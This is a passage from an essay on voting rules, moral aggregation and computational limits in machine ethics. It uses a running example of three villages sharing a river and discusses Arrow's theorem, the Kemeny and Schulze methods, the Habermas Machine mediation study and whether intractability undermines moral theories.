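- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority voting fails the first condition because of cycles. The Borda count gives an option no points for each last place, one for each second-to-last place, and so on. It always produces a ranking, but it fails the independence condition. With the three river plans, the equal rota gets 4 points, the weighted rota 3 and the exemption 2. If Upper then proposes two slightly worse copies of the weighted rota, which every village ranks just below the original, the weighted rota gets 9 points and the equal rota only 8, although no village has changed its ranking of the two.

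### Which condition to give up

None of the three moral views would accept a dictator, but each has a reason to reject some other part of Arrow's problem. Utilitarians think it leaves out the information that matters most, because a ranking doesn't show how much anyone gains. If the exemption gave Upper 11 points instead of 15, every village would rank the plans as before, but the exemption's total would fall from 21 to 17, below that of either rota. A utilitarian would then change the verdict, which breaks the independence condition. Amartya Sen showed that adding information about the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare people with one another. (Harsanyi's theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's, because it considers one set of preferences at a time.)

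Nash's bargaining rule breaks Arrow's independence condition too. It selects the equal rota in case one and the weighted rota in case two, although every village ranks the three plans the same way in both. Nash's condition about removing rejected plans often shares a name with Arrow's, but it concerns which plans are available rather than what people think of them.

Contractarians also have a more basic objection to majority voting, which is that a majority can choose an outcome that gives someone less than their fallback. If Upper's fallback is 7, two villages can still vote for an equal rota that gives Upper 6, and a self-interested Upper will walk away. Requiring unanimity instead would leave the villages as stuck as they were with Pareto's rule, and they would have to go back to bargaining.

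A universalist would question the unrestricted domain. Upper wants a privilege that it couldn't grant to everyone, and a Kantian may see no reason to count that wish. Hume would have the villagers vote on what they approve of from a shared standpoint, rather than on what suits them. That might bring their rankings closer together, but sincere moral judgements can form a cycle, as selfish preferences can. Kantians would also deny that unanimity settles what is right, since all three villages might prefer a plan that leaves the hamlet below Lower without water. Kant's test only separates permissible maxims from impermissible ones, so a Kantian wouldn't expect a complete ranking.

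### How hard it is to count the votes

The Borda count is fast. With 1,000 voters and 20 options, a computer needs only about 20,000 additions.

The Kemeny rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, can take much longer. It selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a voter puts a pair of options in the opposite order. Suppose five households share Upper's ranking of the projects, four share Middle's and two share Lower's. The pond then beats the lining by 7 to 4, the lining beats the weir by 9 to 2, and the weir beats the pond by 6 to 5. Ranking the pond first, the lining second and the weir third gives 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 disagreements. Every other ranking has at least 14, so the Kemeny rule selects the pond. The Borda count gives the lining 13 points, the pond 12 and the weir 8, so it selects the lining.

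There are only six ways to rank three projects, but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to rank 20. A computer that checked a billion rankings a second would take about 77 years to check them all. A better method builds the answer from the best rankings of smaller sets, and considers only about a million sets. This is quick for 20 projects, but the number of sets doubles with each added project. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no method can avoid such growth entirely unless P = NP.

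If the Kemeny rule is too hard to compute, the villages could still vote using the Schulze method. Once the votes for each pair of options are counted, the number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of options. The method compares chains of majorities, and a chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. The pond beats the lining directly with 7 votes. The lining's only chain back to the pond goes through the weir, and its smallest majority is 6 votes, so the pond ranks higher. Upper couldn't change the winner by proposing copies of the weighted rota, because the method is independent of such clones.

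### Letting moral judgements vote

Some researchers want machines to settle moral questions by combining people's judgements. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues proposed modelling many people's moral values and using the models to cast votes. A 2018 proposal by Noothigattu and colleagues, which Conitzer quotes, applies the idea to driverless cars. Each person compares a few dozen pairs of possible accidents, which differ in details such as the number of victims and their ages. A program learns to predict each person's preferences and combines these predictions into a summary. When the car faces a dilemma, it applies a voting rule to the preferences it infers from this summary.

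Conitzer also describes a study of kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The researchers asked people online to choose between patients with different profiles and used the answers to break ties. The tie-breaking mainly affected pairs who were already hard to match, such as those with a blood type O patient.

A vote can correct individual mistakes. If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 65 per cent of the time. But a vote won't correct a prejudice that most voters share.

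Combining sensible judgements can also produce a nonsensical result. In Conitzer's example, three people compare the harm done by a bag of rubbish, a gallon of petrol and clearing some forest.

| Person | Gallons as bad as one bag | Square metres as bad as one gallon | Square metres as bad as one bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Second | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Third | 3 | 200 | 600 |
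| Median | 2 | 200 | 300 |

Each person's answers are consistent, since the first two numbers multiply to give the third. The medians are not, because 2 × 200 is 400, which is not the third median. We could instead choose the consistent set of numbers closest to everyone's answers. If we measure closeness by adding up the differences, the result depends on whether we measure forest in square metres or square centimetres. If we use the logarithms of the numbers, the result no longer depends on the units, and we get 2, 200 and 400. Conitzer reports a proof that, within a natural family of rules and under a minor technical condition, this is the only rule that doesn't depend on the units.

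Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views can't replace moral reasoning. In their main example, a program has to decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous wartime picture of a naked child. Protecting children favours removing it, while its historical importance and its place in the public domain favour leaving it up. If the program permits any option that at least two considerations favour, it may only leave the picture up. If it forbids any option that even one consideration counts against, it may neither remove the picture nor leave it up. A public vote wouldn't remove the need to make such choices, because somebody would have to decide whether people should vote on the picture, on the three considerations or on the rule for combining them.

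We could also treat moral theories as the voters. In *Accounting for Context*, a robot choosing between two rooms does this. It can pick the room that every theory scores lower, which violates the weak Pareto principle. The paper's general proof makes two assumptions. First, if one theory gives x a higher score than another theory gives y, some weights put x ahead of y. Second, circumstances can change the weights in any way, separately for each action. The usual method, a weighted average of the theories' scores, meets the first assumption.

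In its worked example, act utilitarianism scores the left-hand room 1 and the right-hand room 0, while a theory that combines rules with predictions scores them 4 and 3. The theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Because the robot predicts badly, it divides the weight of any judgement that relies on prediction by ten, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For the left-hand room, both theories rely on prediction, so the weights are unchanged and the room scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the right-hand room, the second theory relies on a rule about saving lives, so its weight rises to about 0.87 and the room scores 2.61. The robot therefore chooses the right-hand room, although both theories score the left-hand room higher.

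This result depends on where we put the zero on the second theory's scale. If we subtract 3 from both of its scores, the left-hand room still scores one point higher on that theory, but it now wins by 1 to 0. Shifting the scores like this makes no difference when the weights are the same for every action. So before we give up the Pareto principle on these grounds, we need a reason to put the zero in one place rather than another.

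### A machine that mediates

Mediation aims at terms that people will endorse, rather than a count of who is for and against. The first large test of a machine mediator came from a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

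1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, and the Schulze method selects a winner.
4. The machine repeats this to produce several statements. The participants rank them and write criticisms of the one that comes top.
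5. The machine writes revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online recruitment platform, and only the 200 members of a "virtual citizens' assembly" were a representative sample. (A review of the field, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), wrongly describes all the participants as representative.)

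In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member also wrote statements and earned a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions. These human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and they couldn't revise their statements after criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

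The researchers also measured whether people's views moved closer together. The score was the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scored 60. The average rose by about eight points after deliberation. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth group. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. When people only read each other's opinions, the score didn't change. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the method of mediation may matter more than the use of a machine.

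Minorities made up 29 per cent of participants on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In the citizens' assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while opinions on Brexit didn't change.

These results are encouraging, but nobody had to give anything up. All three villages could endorse a statement that they should share the river fairly and allow for special needs, and still disagree about the rota. Tessler and colleagues reply that even if people still disagree, a statement can give later proposals some common ground. They also admit that the machine can't check facts, so it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. Another drawback they acknowledge is that participants miss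 the chance to build relationships in person. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself saw consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not its goal. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the designers' choices of target, training data and voting method already reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The machine's history supports this. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, the designers tried several ways of combining preferences in an earlier version, from a utilitarian one that gave everyone equal weight to a Rawlsian one that considered only the person who disagreed most. The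 later version uses rankings, partly to avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had several language models summarise opinions drawn from a collection of 3,000 on ten questions, and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minorities. The Habermas Machine's simulated vote, which these models didn't use, may protect minorities better. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

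A more modest use of AI had better results. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views. Their discussions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher in quality than those of groups that hadn't reflected beforehand, and the benefit was greatest where people disagreed.

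*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take so much time. This would save the villagers time, but they would again have to ask whether they had really agreed to terms that a representative accepted for them.

### Where the moral question goes

Before the villages can vote or mediate, they have to settle who takes part. Suppose Upper has 400 households, and Middle and Lower have 150 each. The equal rota wins by two to one if each village has one vote, but the exemption wins by 400 to 300 if each household has one. The hamlet below Lower has no vote in either case unless somebody decides to include it.

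They also have to decide how to weigh the votes. Utilitarians might give more weight to people with more to gain or lose, while Gauthier's bargainers would accept only a system they expected to leave them better off than their fallbacks would. Scanlon would ask which system nobody could reasonably reject. The three views therefore differ about the procedure much as they differed about the river.

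The agenda also raises the question of whether some matters should be open to a vote at all. Baum and Slavkovik discuss Sen's liberalism condition, under which certain choices belong to particular individuals. Sen illustrated how this condition can conflict with the Pareto principle, using the example of a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides about his own reading, only the lewd man reads the book, although both would prefer that only the prude read it.

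Baum and Slavkovik conclude that combining people's views moves the moral question elsewhere but doesn't remove it. They don't reject such procedures, but want the assumptions behind them stated and the procedures kept open to challenge. A proceduralist, who thinks a fair procedure can justify a decision, may agree but reply that moving the question is progress. Upper and Lower may never agree on whether living near the source gives a village a claim to more water, but they may well agree on one vote per household, especially if they settle the rule before they know what they will vote on. Voting also requires far less information than agreeing on everything that matters to them.

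A proceduralist can defend the winning plan as legitimate without claiming that it is the right one. Habermas held that political legitimacy comes from open, reasoned discussion among citizens, as Chatterjee (2026) explains in *Jürgen Habermas saw deliberation as democracy's lifeblood*. A farmer in Upper who loses a fair vote can still think the equal rota is a mistake and have a reason to keep to it, because her neighbours heard her arguments and would have had to accept the result if she had won. She can also try to change their minds next year, whereas an imaginary bargain would give her no one to argue with.

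This is a good answer for people who already have a say, but it helps the hamlet less. Even if its few households could vote, the three villages could outvote them and take all the water. A proceduralist can object that people who have to leave the valley can't take part in the next vote, so a fair procedure can't allow a majority to drive them out. This argument would secure the hamlet enough water to stay, but the villages would still need some other reason to give it more.

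## What computational difficulty shows about a moral theory

A farmer in Upper might deny that any of the three views can supply that reason. He may ask how he could be obliged to adopt the plan with the greatest total welfare, or the terms ideal bargainers would accept, if nobody can work out what they are. If his argument works, it could defeat a theory even when everybody shares its aims.

### The argument that "ought" implies "can"

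Frances Howard-Snyder gave an argument of this kind in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997). Objective consequentialism is the view that we ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Some series of chess moves open to Howard-Snyder would beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, but she can't beat him. Similarly, she argues, one of the actions open to us would have the best consequences, but we usually can't produce them. Since "ought" implies "can", it isn't true that we ought to.

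We can adapt the argument to any of the three views:

1. According to the theory, we ought always to choose the option that meets its standard.
2. In some situations, nobody with limited time and memory can do this.
3. We ought to do something only if we can do it.
4. So in some situations it isn't true that we ought to choose that option, and the theory is false.

Howard-Snyder was concerned with our ignorance of the future, but her chess example fits computational difficulty even better, because nothing on a chessboard is hidden. A player who could calculate far enough would always know the best move.

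The second premise depends on what "can" means. Suppose you have one chance to open a safe and don't know its ten-digit combination. Erik Carlson, replying to Howard-Snyder, argued that in one sense you can open it, because you can dial any ten digits, including the right ones. Howard-Snyder thinks you can do something only if trying would make success very likely. Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, supports her with an example from Eric Wiland. You can type any sequence of words, including an article that explains how to cure AIDS. If this meant you could write the article, ordinary morality would require you to do so, but it doesn't.

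Even in Howard-Snyder's sense of "can", a hardness result doesn't establish the premise, because it concerns methods that must work in every case, and the premise concerns what particular people can do in a particular situation. These three villages may be able to find the best plan for their own river even though no single method would work quickly for every possible river.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" is also less certain than it seems. If Upper eats the grain it promised to its neighbours, it can no longer pay, but the neighbours will say that it still ought to. A defender of the principle can answer that Upper broke its duty when it ate the grain, and now has a different duty to make amends. Howard-Snyder supports the principle by connecting "ought" with responsibility. It would be unfair to blame the villagers for missing a plan they couldn't have found, but their inability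 to find it may only excuse them, without making the plan they chose the right one.

Andrić rejects the first premise. If a certain series of moves would beat Karpov and so have the best consequences, Howard-Snyder's duty is to make those moves, which she can do. She ought to make them because they have the best consequences, but she has no separate duty to produce the best consequences. Howard-Snyder objects that this turns the theory into a huge list of unrelated duties, such as moving a pawn or checking one's email. Andrić replies that the duties belong together because the same kind of fact explains them all.

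He applies the same reasoning to rights. Suppose you open a door and hurt someone, although you had good evidence that nobody would be hurt. A believer in rights can say that you had a duty not to open that door, and that you could easily have kept it. A contractarian can say that the villages ought to adopt a particular plan, and that the agreement of ideal bargainers only explains why.

This reply removes the contradiction, but Howard-Snyder can still complain that she doesn't know which moves to make. Andrić accepts that complaint and believes it is fatal to objective consequentialism.

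### A standard that nobody can apply

Whether computational difficulty refutes a moral theory depends on what the theory is for. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales defended utilitarianism as a criterion of right action rather than a decision procedure. A doctor can know what health is without having a reliable test for every disease. Similarly, utilitarians may be right about what makes a plan best even if nobody can identify the best plan.

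This is the strongest reply to the argument, but a standard still has to affect what we do. Its main use would be in choosing a procedure. To find out whether the villages would do better with a council of elders or a yearly vote, a utilitarian has to compare the effects of each over many years. This is much easier than comparing every possible plan, and the records of other valleys may help. But those records will cover harvests and lawsuits better than quiet resentment or effects on people not yet born.

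Stenseke also argues that if a theory presupposes unrealistic amounts of computation, responsibility becomes hard to assign, because we may be unable to tell whether someone who did harm was wicked or just failed to work out the answer. Bales's defender can judge people by the procedure they followed and their actions by the results, but we then need a standard for procedures as well as one for actions.

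Bales's distinction suits utilitarians better than their rivals. Kant thought ordinary people needed neither science nor philosophy to know how to be honest and good, so he couldn't easily accept a moral test that no human could carry out. Hobbes and Gauthier wanted terms that people could hold one another to, but they can't hold Upper to terms that nobody has found. Scanlon's contractualists want to justify their actions to each other, which is hard to do with a reason that neither side knows.

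### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A moral theory might be usable even if its worst cases are intractable. In *How to build nice robots* (2025), Stenseke suggests that we tend to overlook how often moral theories agree, because we don't think of the easy cases as moral questions. For example, people stop at red lights without calculating anyone's welfare. He is discussing disagreement between theories, but the same bias could make morality look harder to compute than it usually is.

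Ordinary cases may also have a helpful structure. Suppose a plan has 100 clauses, but 90 of them each depend only on the other ten. For each of the 1,024 ways to settle the ten, the villages can settle the 90 one at a time, which takes about 92,000 decisions instead of more than 10³⁰ comparisons. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if the time needed to solve it grows explosively only with some quantity that may stay small, such as the number of clauses the others depend on. Stenseke reports an argument by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij that human thinking is limited to problems of this kind, rather than to those solvable in polynomial time.

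Nobody knows how many moral problems have such a convenient structure, because there is no agreed way to sample them fairly. People may also consult a theory mainly when their habits and rules have failed, and those cases could well be harder than average. Somebody may also make a case hard on purpose. For example, Upper could hide an advantage in a plan with hundreds of clauses that all depend on each other.

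Experience with machine learning gives a reason not to be too pessimistic. Many results suggest that learning from examples should be very hard, yet large models often perform well on new examples, and researchers can't fully explain why. Stenseke therefore advises taking his own theoretical results on learning "with a pinch of salt". He also cites research in which language models reproduced people's moral judgements almost perfectly. This is evidence that machines can learn what people think is right, but it doesn't show that a machine has found the plan with the greatest welfare, since the people it learned from may have been far from finding it.

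### Answers that are nearly best

If the villages cannot find the best plan, they may be content with one that is nearly as good. As with the division of tools, they can sometimes prove that a plan is close to the best without knowing the best one.

But these proofs assume that the payoffs are correct. If Lower has underestimated its drought losses by half, a plan guaranteed to achieve 98 per cent of the greatest calculated total may still work poorly in practice.

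"Nearly best" also means less on some views than on others. For a utilitarian, a plan worth 20 points is only slightly worse than one worth 21. Under Kant's test, a maxim either passes or fails. If a program judged 95 maxims in 100 correctly, some of its five mistakes could still permit people to cheat. A self-interested Upper will refuse terms that leave it one point below its fallback, so those terms do not count as nearly an agreement.

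### The Moral Tractability Thesis

Stenseke thinks computational limits should influence how we study and judge morality. His Moral Tractability Thesis is that moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought are limited to what can be computed with a realistic amount of resources, given some reasonable model of the human mind. It extends a thesis from cognitive science that a theory of how people think must describe something a brain could feasibly compute.

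Psychologists could use the thesis to rule out some explanations of moral behaviour. For example, they could reject without an experiment the proposal that people compare every combination of 60 actions before choosing. Philosophers could use it to test theories that are meant to guide action. Stenseke thinks we may need to revise a theory if following it takes more computation than its followers can manage. He also wants to use the thesis to judge wrongdoers. If someone had the time, memory and knowledge to do better, we have grounds for blaming them.

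The test applies only to theories that are meant to guide action, so a utilitarian who follows Bales can accept the thesis and keep the standard. Using the thesis to assign blame also needs a qualification, because people can choose to remain ignorant. If Upper's farmers never visit the fields downstream, they can't calculate what their neighbours need, but this shouldn't excuse them.

Stenseke also concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Some steps in his argument rest on proofs, and others on how he models moral problems.

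| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| No algorithm can settle every question in first-order logic, or find the best policy for every endless series of partly observed decisions | Proof |
| No fast method solves every case of the NP-hard problems that arise in prediction and strategy | Proof, if P ≠ NP |
| Acting morally means solving problems like these | Choice of model |
| A perfect machine must solve them exactly, in every possible case | Choice of model |
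| Similar limits shape human morality | Hypothesis, which Stenseke says rests on speculative assumptions |

Stenseke models each moral problem as a particular theory frames it. He argues that this is the least demanding approach, because a machine that can't solve one problem as utilitarians frame it can't be a perfect utilitarian in general. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a real machine would ever face the problems in the proofs. No robot makes an endless series of decisions, and a robot that manages one river doesn't need to handle every possible network of causes.

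The argument therefore gives good reason to think that no machine could find the best option in every case somebody might devise, but a machine could still choose rightly in every case it actually faced. In his 2025 thesis, Stenseke more cautiously claims that moral decisions of these kinds involve intractable computation "unless constraining factors are introduced". He recommends building machines that do as well as they can with limited resources, which is also all we can ask of people.

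### Bounded Morality

Kanwal and colleagues try to say exactly what a limited agent gives up. In *Bounded Morality*, they represent a moral situation as a network of parties, with a link wherever one affects another. The welfare at any moment is a sum with one term for each party and one for each link. If Uₜ is the welfare after t steps, the true value of a series of actions is

U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …,

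where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later welfare less weight.

A finite agent works with a simplified network. The network's breadth is the number of parties and links it contains, and its depth is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Suppose the agent uses one unit of effort to represent each party or link, and one more for each season it follows that party or link. The three villages and the two links along the river give a breadth of 5, so with 60 units the agent can look 11 seasons ahead. If it tracks ten households and ten links instead, it can look only 2 seasons ahead.

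This trade-off follows from a formula that Kanwal and colleagues adopt for simplicity, which measures only the effort of following a single plan. It leaves out the number of plans to compare, which they acknowledge can grow exponentially and which is a major source of the difficulty that complexity theorists study.

The agent's regret is the true value of the best series of actions minus the true value of the series it chooses. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary website that has two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. Punishing a user reduces polarisation at first but causes resentment, which spreads. The table gives the value of each policy, and values closer to zero are better.

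| Steps considered | Punish the extremists | Punish the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

An agent that looks two steps ahead will punish all three users, with a regret of about 0.32. One that looks ten steps ahead will spare the connector and have no regret. But an agent that has grouped the connector with the extremists must treat all three alike, so it can't choose the better policy no matter how far ahead it looks.

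The example also shows why regret is hard to use as a guide. To calculate its own regret exactly, an agent would already have to know the value of the best policy. Kanwal and colleagues could calculate regret because they had invented the website, and they approximated the unlimited case by running the model for 2,000 steps.

### Whether moral theories are strategies

Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are strategies suited to different demands. In their account, utilitarianism considers many people and looks moderately far ahead, which works well for large groups whose members don't affect each other much. Contractualism considers few people but looks far ahead, which suits cases where a few people have serious objections. They describe rules as saving effort by removing some actions from consideration, and virtues as trained habits that require no looking ahead, though they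 call all these descriptions caricatures. If the suggestion is right, two people with the same values could disagree because one considers more people and the other looks further into the future.

The contractualist formula scores each plan by the welfare of its worst-off party, added up over time with later welfare discounted. In the river case it selects the equal rota, as Rawls's maximin rule does. But Kanwal and colleagues, citing Scanlon, introduce contractualism with the idea of the strongest reasonable objection, which may not come from the worst-off party. Suppose one plan gives Upper 15 points and Lower 3, while another gives Upper 5 and Lower 3.1. Middle gets 6 either way. The formula selects the second plan, although it leaves Upper 10 points worse off and Lower only 0.1 better off. Many contractualists would think Upper's objection to the second plan much stronger than Lower's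 objection to the first.

The formula also leaves out what each party would get if they failed to agree, so it can't represent a bargain between self-interested parties. It selects the equal rota even if Upper would do better without an agreement.

Low breadth is also a strange choice for contractualism. If we group Middle and Lower together and add their welfare, the equal rota gives Upper 6 and the group 12, the weighted rota gives 10 and 8, and the exemption gives 15 and 6. The weighted rota now has the highest minimum, 8, although Middle and Lower each get less from it than from the equal rota. Contractualists want to hear each person's objection, so they have more reason than most to keep people separate.

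The measure of true value also favours adding up. The utilitarian formula is the same sum, cut off after a certain number of steps, so a utilitarian with unlimited resources would have no regret. Using just the payoffs in the river table, a contractualist who followed the worst-off formula would choose the equal rota and have a regret of 3 with any amount of computing power, but would reply that the exemption is the mistake.

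Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values, and their sum can accommodate different ones. If each party's term were the logarithm of its payoff, the equal rota would have the highest total. Terms for the links could also penalise inequality between neighbours. But the sum would still rank actions by the value of the resulting states, whereas a Kantian asks whether everyone could act on the maxim behind an action. The framework is therefore more useful for showing what a utilitarian loses by taking shortcuts than for explaining why utilitarians and Kantians disagree.

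### Whether difficulty favours one of the views

Stenseke emphasises that applying any moral theory takes the same limited resources, such as time, knowledge and learning. All three views also require predicting what people will do. A Kantian has to know how shopkeepers would respond if everyone stole, a utilitarian how farmers will respond to a new canal, and a contractarian whether Upper will deliver its grain. If difficulty alone refuted a theory, it would threaten every theory that takes much account of how other people behave.

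Still, the views are not equally hard in every case. In a 2022 workshop paper, Stenseke and Christian Balkenius note that the choice of theory, and of an algorithm to carry it out, can greatly affect how long a machine takes to decide. The difference matters to someone building a robot surgeon, but it is weak evidence about which theory is true. The rule "Always obey the oldest person in the room" is easy to apply, but that gives us no reason to believe it. Difficulty could more reasonably decide between two theories that are both meant to guide action and are otherwise equally convincing.

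A faster machine wouldn't change the comparison much. Computer scientists widely accept that any two ordinary kinds of computer differ at most polynomially in the time they need for a problem, so a problem that is intractable for one is intractable for the other. A machine a thousand times faster would cut the 37 years needed for 60 clauses to under two weeks, but it would need 37 years again for 70 clauses. If the villages were choosing the order of their projects, the same speedup would let them consider only two more projects in the same time.

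Better methods can help more than faster machines, because they use structure that an exhaustive search ignores. With cheap sensors, the villages might also measure how much water each field needs. But undecidable problems would remain undecidable, because there is no algorithm for a machine to run. Somebody would also have to specify which objections are reasonable before a machine could apply Scanlon's test, and the villages may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about the water.
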